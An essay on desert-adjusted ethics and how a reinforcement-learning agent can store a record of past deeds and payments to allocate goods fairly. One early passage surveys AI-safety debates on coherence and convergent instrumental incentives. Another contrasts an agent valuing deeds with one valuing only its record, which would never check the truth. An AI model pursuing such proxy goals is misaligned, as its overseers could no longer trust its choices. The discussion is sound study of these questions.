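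Interactions can also arise without desert. Suppose you want people to have equal welfare over their whole lives, and Ann had six units yesterday while Bo had none. With ten units to give today, you should give Ann two and Bo eight, which brings each of them to eight. Here the past matters because of what people received, regardless of what they did. Average utilitarianism has a stranger interaction if it averages over everyone who ever lives. Adding a child with six units of welfare raises the average if people so far have averaged five, but lowers it if they have averaged seven. Parfit thought it absurd that research on the ancient Egyptians could bear on whether to have a child. But few people find it absurd to ask who did the work before dividing the pay, so the objection can't be to interactions in general.

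### Every pattern of choice maximises something

If value can depend on the whole history in any way at all, we can infer nothing about how someone will act from the claim that they maximise value. This problem has come up in a debate about artificial intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. His argument relies on theorems in decision theory, one of which shows that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. One axiom, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. An agent who violates the axioms can end up paying for nothing. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco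 to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

The traveller seems to have wasted $150 if we compare only the states at the beginning and the end, but she may have wanted a round trip. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that we can always find some such explanation for behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his construction with a creature that just twitches on the ground. We assign utility 1 to whatever the creature in fact does in each situation, where a situation includes the entire history so far, and 0 to anything else. The creature then maximises utility by twitching.

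A small change makes the construction work at every step, even after a mistake. The change is to give a history one point each time the agent does what it is disposed to do, given everything that has happened before. The agent then gets the highest possible score over any finite period, from any starting point and whatever its dispositions are.

The same construction works for the division of goods. Suppose an official gives eight units to the worker on most days, but on the second Thursday of each month gives them to whoever has the shorter surname. Under some ranking of histories, each of these decisions leads to the best available history. So the claim that right acts lead to the best history is compatible with any code of conduct. A desert theory gets its content from further claims about which histories are better.

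Letting value depend only on states would avoid the problem, but Ngo points out that it would also exclude some natural goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years, and the world need not contain a reliable record in any single year of whether this has happened. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Rewarding Ann for work that left no trace is the same kind of goal.

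If the laws of nature are reversible, the exact present state of every particle determines who worked last week, so the traces are never really gone. Ngo replies that this would give preferences over states all the same problems as preferences over histories. A utility function that can pick out any arrangement of particles can pick out any past, so the twitching creature would again be maximising some utility function.

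Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor guide to how real agents will behave. He later added that he was no longer confident his definitions of coherence over states and over histories were useful, though he still supported the argument overall.

### Coherent behaviour and coherent preferences

Grace gives the best reply. She accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but argues that it is still informative, because an argument can show that some behaviour is much less likely without ruling it out. She also distinguishes behaviour that an observer can describe as coherent from an agent that is coherent given the preferences and beliefs that actually produce its behaviour.

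In one of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays a dollar more than at the start and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant may like this exact sequence of purchases, or just like talking to the salesperson. But if it actually cares about the user's money and fitness, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. It will probably change into something similar that wastes less money, and is very unlikely to start liking that sequence of purchases.

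Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent. She also admits that it isn't clear what makes something inside an agent a preference. This gap matters because if we can identify preferences only through behaviour, Shah's construction applies again. But her distinction is sound in ordinary cases. A committee that means to reward work, but through a clerical error rewards people in alphabetical order, has made a mistake by its own standards, even though some ranking of histories favours alphabetical order.

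Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, later examined how the implications of coherence depend on what an agent's preferences are about, in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (2021). Suppose one door leads to a single final outcome and another leads to a choice among three. If you rank the four outcomes at random, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four, so most coherent agents will go through it. Turner showed that such results hold for preferences over outcomes in a range of settings, but not for preferences over complete histories of actions and observations. When every action leads to equally many possible histories, and an agent may rank them in any order, coherence gives no reason to expect one action more than another.

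### What a desert theory rules out

Desert-adjusted theories also restrict the ranking, but they must let it depend on the past. Suppose that either Ann or Bo did the work, on either Monday or Tuesday, which makes four possible pasts. For each past, an allocator's rule picks one of three divisions, 8/2, 5/5 or 2/8, and the allocator strictly prefers that division. (Without strict preference, the choices might only show that the allocator is indifferent.) There are 3⁴ = 81 such rules, and each maximises some ranking of histories.

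Desert theories such as Arrhenius's hold that histories matter only through the welfare people have and the welfare they deserve. If working on Monday rather than Tuesday doesn't change what anyone deserves, the allocator must choose the same division in both cases. An allocator that gives Ann eight units for working on Monday but five for the same work on Tuesday violates this condition. Only nine of the 81 rules satisfy it.

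Names don't matter either. If Ann and Bo swap both welfare and desert, the outcome is exactly as good as before, because the same function applies to each of them. An allocator violates this condition if it gives Ann eight of the units when she did the work but divides them equally when Bo did it. Three rules remain: favouring the worker, favouring the one who did no work, and always dividing equally.

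The last condition is that a better fit between welfare and desert is never worse. This needs care, because on Skow's function extra welfare adds value even when it makes the fit worse. Carlson's first requirement, that exact desert must beat every other division when the total allows it, avoids the difficulty by holding the total fixed. An allocator that always divides the ten units equally refutes the condition, as does one that favours the person who did no work. Only the rule that gives the worker eight units is left. (Carlson's wording is stronger than "never worse", and it has to be. A total utilitarian thinks all three divisions are equally good, and so agrees that the better fit is never worse.)

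These conditions answer the triviality argument only if the theory also specifies what people deserve. Otherwise, an allocator that gives Ann two units after she worked on Tuesday can claim that Tuesday work by people called Ann earns only two units. The condition about names doesn't prevent this, because it applies to people whose desert levels are already settled and doesn't restrict how those levels are set. If the allocator can choose desert levels to suit its decisions, all 81 rules are allowed again.

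So a desert theory must specify which deeds earn what before anyone looks at how the goods were divided. Even without the full account that Arrhenius found missing, it can exclude many rules. If a person's name and the day of the week earn nothing, 78 of the 81 rules are excluded, even if no one has decided whether work earns eight units or two.

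## Writing past deeds into the state of a decision process

An agent that divides goods day after day would find it unwieldy to consult the whole history at each choice. Computer scientists usually work with a smaller object, the Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, which is a number that depends on the state, the action and the next state. A discount factor can also make later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent looks for a good policy by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities or the rewards in advance.

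Such a process has the Markov property, meaning that the present state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next and its value. A policy can then base each action on the current state, regardless of how the agent got there.

The case of Ann and Bo violates this property. Suppose the state is the room as it is this morning, and the actions are the possible divisions of ten units. On Skow's function, giving Ann eight units and Bo two is worth 10.00 if Ann did the work and 8.07 if Bo did. But the state, the action and the next state are the same in both cases, so the reward function must return the same number for both. The reward depends on who did the work, which the state omits, but the transitions don't, because the units go where the agent sends them.

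Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe many ordinary tasks with this structure. In one, a care robot should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether the patient should take a pill now depends on when he took the last one, which the robot may not be able to tell by looking at him.

### Adding a desert record

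The usual fix is to add enough of the past to the state. Thiébaux and colleagues credit this approach to a 1996 paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. If a robot should bring coffee only when someone has asked for it, the state can include whether anyone has asked. For Ann and Bo, one bit is enough, with 0 for "Ann worked" and 1 for "Bo worked".

A record that has to last for more than one morning also needs a rule for updating it. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, define a memory by its possible contents, its initial content, and a function that computes the next content from the present one, the action and the next state. A desert record can follow the same pattern:

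1. For each person, store d, the welfare she deserves for everything she has done so far, and w, the welfare she has received so far. Both start at zero, unless people deserve something just for being people.
2. When she does something that affects her desert, add the amount it earns to d.
3. When the agent gives her x units, add x to w.
4. Set the agent's reward to the change in total value, ΣV(w′, d′) − ΣV(w, d), where the primes mark the updated record and the sums run over everyone.

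The room and the record together form the augmented state. The next record depends only on the present record and on what happens in this step, so the augmented process has the Markov property. Someone still has to observe each deed when it happens, but nobody has to investigate it later.

Step 4 makes the rewards sum to the final value minus the initial one. The first reward is V₁ − V₀, the second is V₂ − V₁, and so on, so the intermediate values cancel. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction to share rewards fairly among several recipients. In its smallest example, the agent can give one more unit to either of two recipients. The unit should go to the second if they have 10 and 2 so far, and to the first if they have 2 and 10, although the agent is in the same state both times.

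If the agent is rewarded for changes in value, its reward also changes when someone's desert changes, even if nobody gets paid. This matters if the agent can influence what people do.

When chance affects who gets what, an agent can maximise either the value of the expected amounts or the expected value of the actual amounts, two criteria that Vamplew and Foale (2026) distinguish in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. Suppose Ann and Bo each deserve five units, and the agent tosses a coin and gives all ten to the winner. Each of them can expect five, so under the first criterion the toss is as good as an equal split, which is worth 10. Under the second, the toss is worth only 8.56, the value of the actual outcome whichever way the coin lands. A theory that ranks outcomes needs the second criterion. Siddique and colleagues say they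 are maximising the first, but their theorem about augmented states is about the second, so it applies to desert.

### Paying once for each deed

The record has to include payments as well as deeds. Suppose a day's work earns eight units for whoever does it and two for the other person, who stays on call. Ann works on Monday and Bo on Tuesday, and the agent has ten units to divide each evening. By Tuesday evening, each deserves ten units in total.

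| | Monday's division (Ann / Bo) | Tuesday's division | Totals | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of deeds and payments | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 10 / 10 | 20.00 |
| Record of deeds only | 8 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 13 / 7 | 19.77 |

If the record omits payments, then on Tuesday it shows that two people deserve ten units each, but not that Ann already has eight. The agent therefore divides the new units equally and pays Ann again for part of Monday's work. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a simpler case of the same problem, in which an agent should earn a reward only the first time it reaches a goal. They solve it by adding one bit that records whether the agent has already reached the goal.

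With Carlson's formula, an agent can store just the balance, d − w, and reduce it with each payment, because the value of a payment depends only on how far the person is above or below her desert level. With Skow's, the agent must store both d and w. The value of a payment then depends on the fraction of her desert level the person already has, so two people who are each one unit short can have unequal claims to the next unit.

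### What a record is worth

One remembered bit, recording whether Ann or Bo worked, can replace the witness's testimony. If the two are equally likely to have worked and the agent sees only the room, its best division is 5 and 5, because swapping their shares wouldn't change the expected value and each extra unit adds less than the one before. The bit raises the value from 9.46 to 10.00, the same gain of 0.54 that the testimony provides.

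This figure is low partly because the agent can hedge. If 8/2 and 2/8 were the only options, an agent without a record would expect 9.04, and the bit would be worth 0.96. The bit is also worth less to an agent that has a good idea of who worked. If the agent is 90 percent sure it was Ann, it should give her about 7.6 units, which has an expected value of 9.82. Certainty would then add only 0.18.

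The 90 percent probability can be the record. When an agent cannot observe the true state, it can store a probability for each possibility and update these probabilities as evidence comes in. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the classical result that the best policy based on such probabilities does as well as the best policy based on everything the agent has observed. So if the agent can't find out who worked, it can forget the individual clues without further loss, as long as it keeps the probability it calculated from them.

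Vamplew and Foale have an example in which memory is worth much more. Chance gives four units to one of two recipients, and then the agent gives four units to either of them. The value of the outcome is the amount the worse-off recipient has. With a record of the first step, the agent always gives to the other recipient and gets 4. Without one, it gives to the same recipient half the time and leaves the other with nothing. Its average is then 2.

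They then add an alternative first step, which leads to three units for each recipient. An agent with a record should ignore this option, because it can get 4. An agent that knows it will have no record should take it and get 3, so the record is now worth 1 rather than 2. An agent that learned its policy with a record and then has to work without one does worst, because it still chooses the risky first step and averages 2.

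This can easily happen in practice. An ordinary reinforcement learner no longer needs rewards once it has learned a policy, so its designers can remove the equipment that measured them, such as the thermal cameras and motion sensors in some robotics laboratories. But an agent that relies on past rewards must keep receiving them. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to estimate the missing rewards, and training the agent on the same estimates so that it learns to choose the safe option. Similarly, an agent that allocates by desert needs continuing information about deeds, and if it will have to estimate them, it should be trained on the same kind of estimates.

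### How much to keep

Suppose that each day either Ann or Bo works. After T days, there are 2ᵀ possible histories of who worked when, which is already more than a billion after thirty days. A record can be much smaller, depending on what the theory of desert needs to know. (Payments need similar treatment.)

| Record | Possible contents after T days | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 2ᵀ | Nothing |
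| Number of days each person worked | T + 1 | The order of the days |
| Last N days only | 2ᴺ | Everything earlier |
| State of a finite automaton | A fixed number | Anything that requires unlimited counting |
| Discounted total, rounded | A fixed number | Old deeds, gradually |

If every day's work earns the same amount, the state can record just the number of days worked. It needs the full history only if the order of deeds matters in complicated ways, for example because good deeds earn more after a run of bad ones.

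A finite automaton is a device with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as events occur. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine, a finite automaton that also determines an agent's reward. In their example, a robot has to take coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. The machine starts in a state where arriving at the office earns nothing, and moves to a second state when the robot picks up coffee. In that state, arriving at the office earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward depends on the past only through the machine's current state.

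A finite automaton with two states can keep track of whether Ann or Bo worked last, but no finite automaton can keep track of which of them has worked more days. That question has only three answers (Ann, Bo, or neither), but the automaton must store the size of the lead, which can grow without limit. More generally, Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can keep track of how well each person is doing if and only if that measure has finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that produce it. They add that this may not matter in practice, since an agent that runs for a limited time never needs to count very high.

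A ceiling on desert would make the required memory finite if each deed earned a fixed amount until the person reached the ceiling. The required memory would still be infinite if desert approached a limit without reaching it, as when each good deed earns half as much as the one before, because every further deed would produce a new desert level to store.

Later work extends these machines. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters, which can store running totals. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) introduces machines for rewards that are noisy as well as dependent on the past, and a way for an agent to learn the machine from experience. Reward machines usually rely on separate, hand-written code that outputs only a yes or a no for whether an event has happened. In *Do It for HER* (2026), Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues allow conditions on numbers and other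 data in the specification itself, such as picking up the object with a certain ID if it weighs less than 10. A desert theorist would need something similar to specify which deeds earn what, because whether someone "worked" is seldom a yes-or-no matter.

Comparisons between people can require larger records. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) simulate a hiring agent that should treat similar applicants alike. Comparing each new applicant with everyone before them soon becomes unmanageable, so the agent uses only a window of recent decisions. If it rejected an applicant after hiring someone just like her, it would not count this as unequal treatment if the earlier decision fell outside the window.

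### Learning to use the record

Alamdari and colleagues begin with two ways of sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. In one, the first country gets 40,000 doses in the first two months and the second gets 40,000 in the last two. In the other, each country gets 10,000 a month. Both plans give each country the same total, but under the first plan the second country gets no doses for two months.

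They distinguish kinds of fairness by when it is assessed. Each kind uses a function that takes the history so far and returns a score for every person affected, such as the number of doses received. Long-term fairness depends only on the scores at the end, periodic fairness on the scores at regular intervals, and anytime fairness on the scores at every step. Bounded fairness depends on the scores at moments that meet some condition, such as each time another million doses have gone out.

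Desert theories face the same choice. The rewards in step 4 of the desert record add up to the final value, so they measure long-term fairness. If Ann's employer pays her thirty years late, she still ends up with what she deserves, and the delay doesn't reduce the agent's total reward. If the agent were instead rewarded each day with the level of value, rather than the change in it, every day of delay would lower the total.

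A bigger record also slows learning. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) points out that what an agent learns about an action under one record does not carry over to the same action under another, even if the world responds in the same way. For example, an agent could learn how to pay Ann when she worked and still not know how to pay Bo when he worked.

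FairQCM, an algorithm by Alamdari and colleagues, avoids this waste. It is a version of Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward from each action in each state and corrects the estimates as it goes. After every real step, FairQCM also calculates what would have happened with different records. This requires no further actions, because the algorithm is given the rule for updating the record and the formula for the reward. If the agent divides ten units 8/2 when Ann worked, it can also calculate the reward for making that division when Bo worked, and learn from both. The algorithm chooses the alternative records before the result of the action is known. If it added them only after winning a lottery, for example, it would overestimate the chance of winning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the basic version, which stores a separate estimate for every case, converges to the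 best policy under standard conditions.

They tested a neural-network version in two simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps and has five customers, each present 80 percent of the time. The agent chooses who gets the doughnut, which is wasted if that person is absent. The reward is zero if the doughnut is wasted. Otherwise, it is the sum of the logarithms of one plus each customer's total, which favours equal shares. In the second, a bank lends to four people in two groups whose initial chances of repaying are 50 and 90 percent. The bank's goal is to give both groups the same number of loans while making a profit of at least 10 percent.

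FairQCM scored higher on fairness than the other learning methods in both simulations, and every method in the second simulation made the required profit. One of the others, a recurrent network, has no explicit record and must learn what to remember. It did better than some agents with explicit records and stopped wasting doughnuts sooner.

In the doughnut shop, FairQCM used the same record as one of the agents it beat, so its advantage came from the extra calculated experiences. It also trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for that agent. The result shows that an agent can learn from fewer real decisions if it does more computation, which is worthwhile when each real decision affects someone. It is weaker evidence about desert, because both simulations count only what people received. The framework can account for desert, since the scores can depend on anything in the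 history, including who baked the doughnuts.

Desert is hard to track with learned memory because the reward can come well after the deed that should be remembered. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks by whether the ordinary reward trains the agent at the moments when its memory should change. If an agent is rewarded only on payday, it gets no signal on the day Ann works that her work is worth remembering.

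Siddique and colleagues try adding a record after training. They start with an agent that has learned to maximise the total and leave it unchanged, but add a second network that receives the running totals and adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, this gave the most balanced populations of any method they tried. It helped much less in a simulation of a farm with four crops. With one learning algorithm, the yield from the worst crop rose only from 0.01 to 0.03, while an agent trained for fairness from the start got 52. With two other algorithms, even training for fairness left the worst crop with almost nothing. The second network may have helped so little on the farm because adjusting probabilities has little effect on actions that the original agent almost never takes.

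### Letting old deeds fade

Running totals keep growing. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that this eventually prevents an agent from learning. If a person can receive up to u units at each step, her total after t further steps can be anything up to (t + 1)u, so the agent keeps meeting numbers it has never seen before. Kumar and Yeoh propose shrinking the old total at each step before adding the new amount:

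Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is what the person receives at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent remembers, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. For any γ below 1, the total cannot exceed u/(1 − γ).

| γ | Steps until an old amount counts half | Largest possible total, if u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 100 |

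If the agent rounds totals to the nearest tenth, a plain total can take about 100,000 different values after 10,000 steps, while a discounted one with γ = 0.99 never takes more than about 1,000. This reduction depends on rounding. Without it, a count of days worked over T days has T + 1 possible values, but a discounted count with γ = 0.9 has 2ᵀ, because it is different for every pattern of days. Discounting also doesn't stop the combinations from multiplying as people are added. Two people with 1,000 possible totals each give a million combinations.

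Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea with ten recipients and two items to give out at each step. Two of the recipients always benefited a lot from an item, so an agent that considered only the present would always favour them. Each agent trained for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. The agent with plain totals did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents with discounted totals stayed fair at every episode length. A γ of 0.9 was enough when the agent maximised the product of everyone's totals, but maximising the lowest total required 0.99.

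These results don't establish that perfect memory makes learning intractable. A million steps is 10,000 short episodes but only 100 of the longest ones, and Kumar and Yeoh mention that the poorly performing agents sometimes seemed to be catching up by the end. Another way to keep the numbers small, when the goal is to raise the lowest total, is to store only how far each person is ahead of the worst-off. The agent needs to know nothing more, and under a fair policy nobody gets far ahead. Alamdari and colleagues tested a record of this kind, but Kumar and Yeoh did not. For desert, the equivalent is the difference between what each person deserves and what they have, which stays small if the agent promptly gives people what they deserve. An agent that uses Carlson's formula could store these differences and never discount anything.

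Kumar and Yeoh measured fairness with undiscounted totals, so the agents that discounted the past did better by a standard that counts all of the past equally. This is a good reason to use discounting as an aid to learning, but it doesn't show that old deeds matter less.

They also offer a moral reason: people give less weight to distant events and become more willing to forgive wrongs as time passes. In their example, Alice is alone for ten steps and receives everything, and then Bob arrives. An agent with a perfect memory gives Bob item after item until he catches up, which may be unfair to Alice. Discounting reduces the problem, but a desert record deals with it more directly. Bob's claim to catch up then depends on whether he did anything to deserve those earlier items, such as working for them somewhere else, and not on how recent they are or how late he arrived.

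Discounting deeds is much less appealing when someone is waiting to be paid. Suppose Ann did a job a week ago that earned her eight units, Bo did the same job today, and neither has received anything. With γ = 0.9 per day, Ann's desert has fallen to 3.8, so dividing ten units in proportion to desert would give her 3.2 and Bo 6.8. After a month without pay, the agent would owe her only a third of a unit for the job, so an employer who treated wages this way would save money by paying late.

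If only payments fade from the record, Ann's wages slowly disappear and the agent pays her again for the same work. If deeds and payments fade at the same rate, the balance between them also fades at that rate, because γd − γw = γ(d − w). Someone who has exactly what she deserves is unaffected, but an unpaid worker gradually loses her claim, and a thief gradually stops counting as having too much.

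Many people would accept forgetting in the thief's case but not in the worker's, and the evidence about forgiveness that Kumar and Yeoh cite concerns only wrongs. A record can let wrongs fade while keeping good deeds and payments in full. If wrongs fade with γ = 0.99 per day, a theft that lowered someone's desert by 50 units would lower it by only 1.3 after a year, and Ann would still deserve her eight. But the totals for good deeds and payments would again grow without limit, unless the formula allows the agent to store only the difference between them.

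## What a record of deeds leaves out

However an agent shortens its record, the record will contain less than the history does. Whether this matters depends on how closely the agent has to follow the theory of desert, and there are three standards it might have to meet:

1. In the cases that actually arise, it makes the same choices as someone who accepts the theory and knows the whole history.
2. It makes the same choices as that person in every possible case.
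3. It also makes them for the same reasons.

Philosophers who consequentialize a moral theory usually aim at the second standard, and some deliberately stop there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Seth Lazar, who ranks outcomes to match a non-consequentialist theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what the theory implies when information is incomplete. He doesn't need the ranking to explain why acts are right. Someone who builds a desert record has much the same purpose.

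The one-bit record of whether Ann or Bo worked meets the first standard as long as exactly one of them works each day. It fails the second because they might both work and deserve five units each. The bit would still have to be 0 or 1, so one of them would get eight units and the other would get two. Running totals of what each person deserves and has received would handle this case. In general, a record meets the second standard if, for any two histories that produce the same record, the same choices are right both now and after any later events.

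The third standard is harder to apply. An agent using a flawless record of what people did gives Ann eight units because that division has the highest value given the record, while someone who believes in desert gives them to her because she worked. Whether these reasons differ is part of a larger dispute about consequentialism, but most of what a record leaves out also affects choices.

### Adding up good and bad deeds

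A review of Kagan's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that his graphs can put a person of great virtue and great vice at the same peak as a "bland" person who has little of either. Suppose everyone starts out deserving 50 units. Eve's kindness has raised her figure by 60 and her cruelty has lowered it by 60, while Finn has done nothing notable. The record contains 50 for both.

On Kagan's view this loses nothing, because he adds up virtue and vice, so Eve and Finn deserve the same. The reviewer objects to this adding, because if you have been very cruel to someone, you may never be able to make up for it fully, even by being generous to that same person. The reviewer thinks this is much of why people need forgiveness.

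If forgiveness matters, the single number fails the second standard. Suppose Eve's victim forgives her, and this cancels the 60 units she lost for her cruelty. She now deserves 110, while Finn still deserves 50, but an agent that stored only 50 for each of them can't work out that her level should rise by 60. Separate totals for good and bad deeds would fix this if she had one victim. If she had several, the record would need an entry for each, because one victim cannot forgive her on behalf of the others.

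The reviewer also raises a problem that more detail about deeds would not fix. After the Second World War, West German courts gave very light sentences to some people who bore heavy guilt for Nazi crimes. Suppose such a man deserves −50 units and has 20, and a short sentence would bring him down to 15. On any formula that rewards a closer fit, the sentence is an improvement as far as desert goes. The reviewer doubts this, because a token punishment can in a sense close the account and may be worse than no punishment. To represent this view, the record would have to include whether a court has closed the case, and the formula would have to use that as well as w and d.

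### Why someone deserves it, and from whom

A desert claim can include who should provide the thing deserved. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an elderly professor deserves some respect from his unruly students. Suppose their respect would raise his welfare by five units, so the record lists what he deserves as a 5. An agent could then satisfy the claim by sending him a case of wine that he would enjoy just as much. To prevent this, the record would have to list "respect from his students" instead of a number of units, and no amount of welfare from anyone else would satisfy the claim.

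Joel Feinberg, whose 1970 essay shaped much of the later work on desert, thought that what people most basically deserve is always an attitude, such as approval or disapproval. People deserve grades and penalties because these are fitting ways to express such attitudes. If he is right, a record of deserved welfare leaves out the attitudes and covers only their expression, so an agent could give everyone exactly the welfare they deserve without giving anyone the attitude they most basically deserve.

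The number also omits the desert base, which is what makes a person deserve something. This omission may seem more serious if desert relates three things (a person, what she deserves, and the base) than if it relates only the first two. On the three-place view, "Ann deserves eight units" is incomplete, and so is a record that contains only names and amounts. On the two-place view, the record contains complete facts about what people deserve but doesn't explain why they deserve it.

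Napoletano argues that the three-place view leads to a regress. Everyone agrees that the base explains why a person deserves something. But if desert facts have three parts, the base must explain a fact of the form "Ann deserves eight units because of B." This fact already contains a base, B, and needs a further base to explain it, which requires another three-part fact, and so on without end. If desert relates only Ann and the eight units, her work explains this fact and there is no regress.

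Defenders of the three-place view point out that it would be absurd to deserve something for no reason at all. Napoletano replies that this shows only that desert facts have explanations, as most facts do. If you tell me you are going to the store, I expect you to have a reason, but "is going to" relates only you and the store. He also imagines someone who accepts an expert's word that a person deserves something, without knowing why. This may be irresponsible, but it does not misuse the concept of desert. The same applies to an agent that reads what a person deserves as a number in a record, without knowing the reasons for it.

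The regress argument seems right, but the base is still worth recording. Suppose the record shows that Ann deserves 20 units for several jobs, and we then discover that Bo did one of them. The agent can move the right amount from her total to his only if the record lists each job and what it earned. The agent also needs that list to correct the totals if we change our minds about how much a kind of work earns. Napoletano stresses that bases matter as much on his view as on the other.

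### The record and the deed

Suppose a clerk enters Ann's name for a day when Bo worked. The agent gives Ann eight units and Bo two. This division is worth 10.00 according to the record but only 8.07 in fact. The mistake changes what the agent believes, but not who worked or what Ann and Bo deserve.

It matters whether the agent's goal is about the deeds or about the record of them. An agent whose goal is about deeds treats the record as evidence, and if it knows its records are sometimes wrong, it will give up some value to find out for certain who worked. An agent whose goal is about the record would give up nothing to find out, because it already knows what the record contains. The two agents might behave alike for years if nobody offered them a way to check who worked.

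An agent with the right goal can improve its record by storing probabilities, but it must not reduce them to a single expected value. Suppose one man certainly deserves −45 units. Another is 90 percent likely to be guilty, and deserves −50 if he is guilty and nothing if he is innocent. His expected desert is also −45, but few people would punish the two men alike.

Scholars disagree about how sure we must be that someone deserves punishment before we punish them. Negative retributivism is the view that punishing someone is permissible only if they deserve it. Adam Kolber, a legal scholar, has suggested that this view would require us to be impossibly certain of a person's desert. *Retributivism and Uncertainty* (2018) replies that negative retributivists can tolerate a high level of uncertainty. A theory that ranks outcomes sets the threshold by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes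 are. If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the agent should punish only when it is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure of guilt. If it is a hundred times as bad, the agent should be about 99 percent sure.

A record can't include deeds that left no evidence or haven't happened yet. The blog post *Against Desert Part 3* criticises Kagan's suggestion that what a person deserves stays the same throughout life. This would make desert depend on future choices and imply that people who later turn out bad already deserve to suffer as babies. A record of the past could then support only a forecast of what someone deserves. The implication about babies seems a good reason to reject the view, even apart from the difficulty of keeping records for it.

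### Suffering and rewards that come by accident

A criminal escapes the police but is later crippled in a car accident, and so suffers exactly as much as he deserved. Feit and Kershnar hold in *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* that this is just as good in itself as the same amount of suffering imposed through a reliable legal process. They admit that we may prefer the legal process, but suggest that this may be only because it brings other goods, such as the victim's pleasure at learning that the criminal suffered.

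Donelson (2022), in *Natural Punishment*, considers a man who robs a food vendor and is critically injured when the gun in his waistband goes off as he escapes. The injury results from the crime, but nobody inflicted it to punish him. Donelson proposes that American courts should treat such injuries as genuine punishment and reduce the sentence accordingly. The case suggests at least three rules for what counts towards deserved suffering.

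| Cause of the suffering | Any suffering counts | It must result from the crime | Someone must impose it because of the crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated car accident | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| The robber's own gun | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| A court's sentence | Counts | Counts | Counts |

A record of total welfare alone is enough to apply the first rule. Under that rule, if a man deserves to lose 30 units and loses 30 in a car accident, he doesn't have to lose any more. Under the other two rules he still has to lose another 30, so the agent needs to know what caused each change in his welfare, which a longer record can include.

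The first rule is the simplest, but if any suffering counts, so does suffering from before the crime. Someone who had a terrible illness at ten might already have suffered everything he comes to deserve at forty. The same problem arises with rewards. Suppose Ann deserves eight units of welfare for some work, and the next day she finds money in the street that raises her welfare by eight units. On the first rule she now has what she deserves, but most people would say she is still owed her wages. If she has a contract, some of that reaction may be about entitlement, but it doesn't disappear when we imagine she worked as a volunteer and deserves thanks.

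These cases separate two claims that usually go together: that it is good for people to get what they deserve, and that there is a reason to give it to them. *Hitting Retributivism Where It Hurts* (Hanna 2019) describes the common view that desert involves at least one of these claims, and presents evidence that many people have intuitions inconsistent with that view. *Deontological Desert* (2022) notes that deontologists, who believe in duties that don't depend on which outcome is best, usually prefer to understand desert in terms of duties. If we have a duty to thank Ann, her finding money in the street does not fulfill it. The agent could record whether anyone has thanked her, but it would then be recording whether people had done their duty, as well as how much welfare she had.

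### When desert depends on itself

The desert record's rule for adding what each deed earns can become circular when the deed is treating someone else as she deserves. What Frank earns by how he treats Stella then depends on what she deserves, which may depend on how she treats Frank.

Kagan used this circle to argue that what people deserve cannot depend on whether they do what morality requires. His simplest example, as Skow presents it in *A Solution to the Problem of Indeterminate Desert* (2012), has only one moral requirement, to give others what they deserve, and only two things to deserve, love and hate. People deserve love if they meet the requirement and hate if they don't. Suppose Frank and Stella love each other. Nothing in the theory or the facts settles whether they both deserve love or both deserve hate. If both deserve love, each gives the other what they deserve, so both meet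 the requirement and deserve love. If both deserve hate, each fails to give the other what they deserve, so both violate the requirement and deserve hate.

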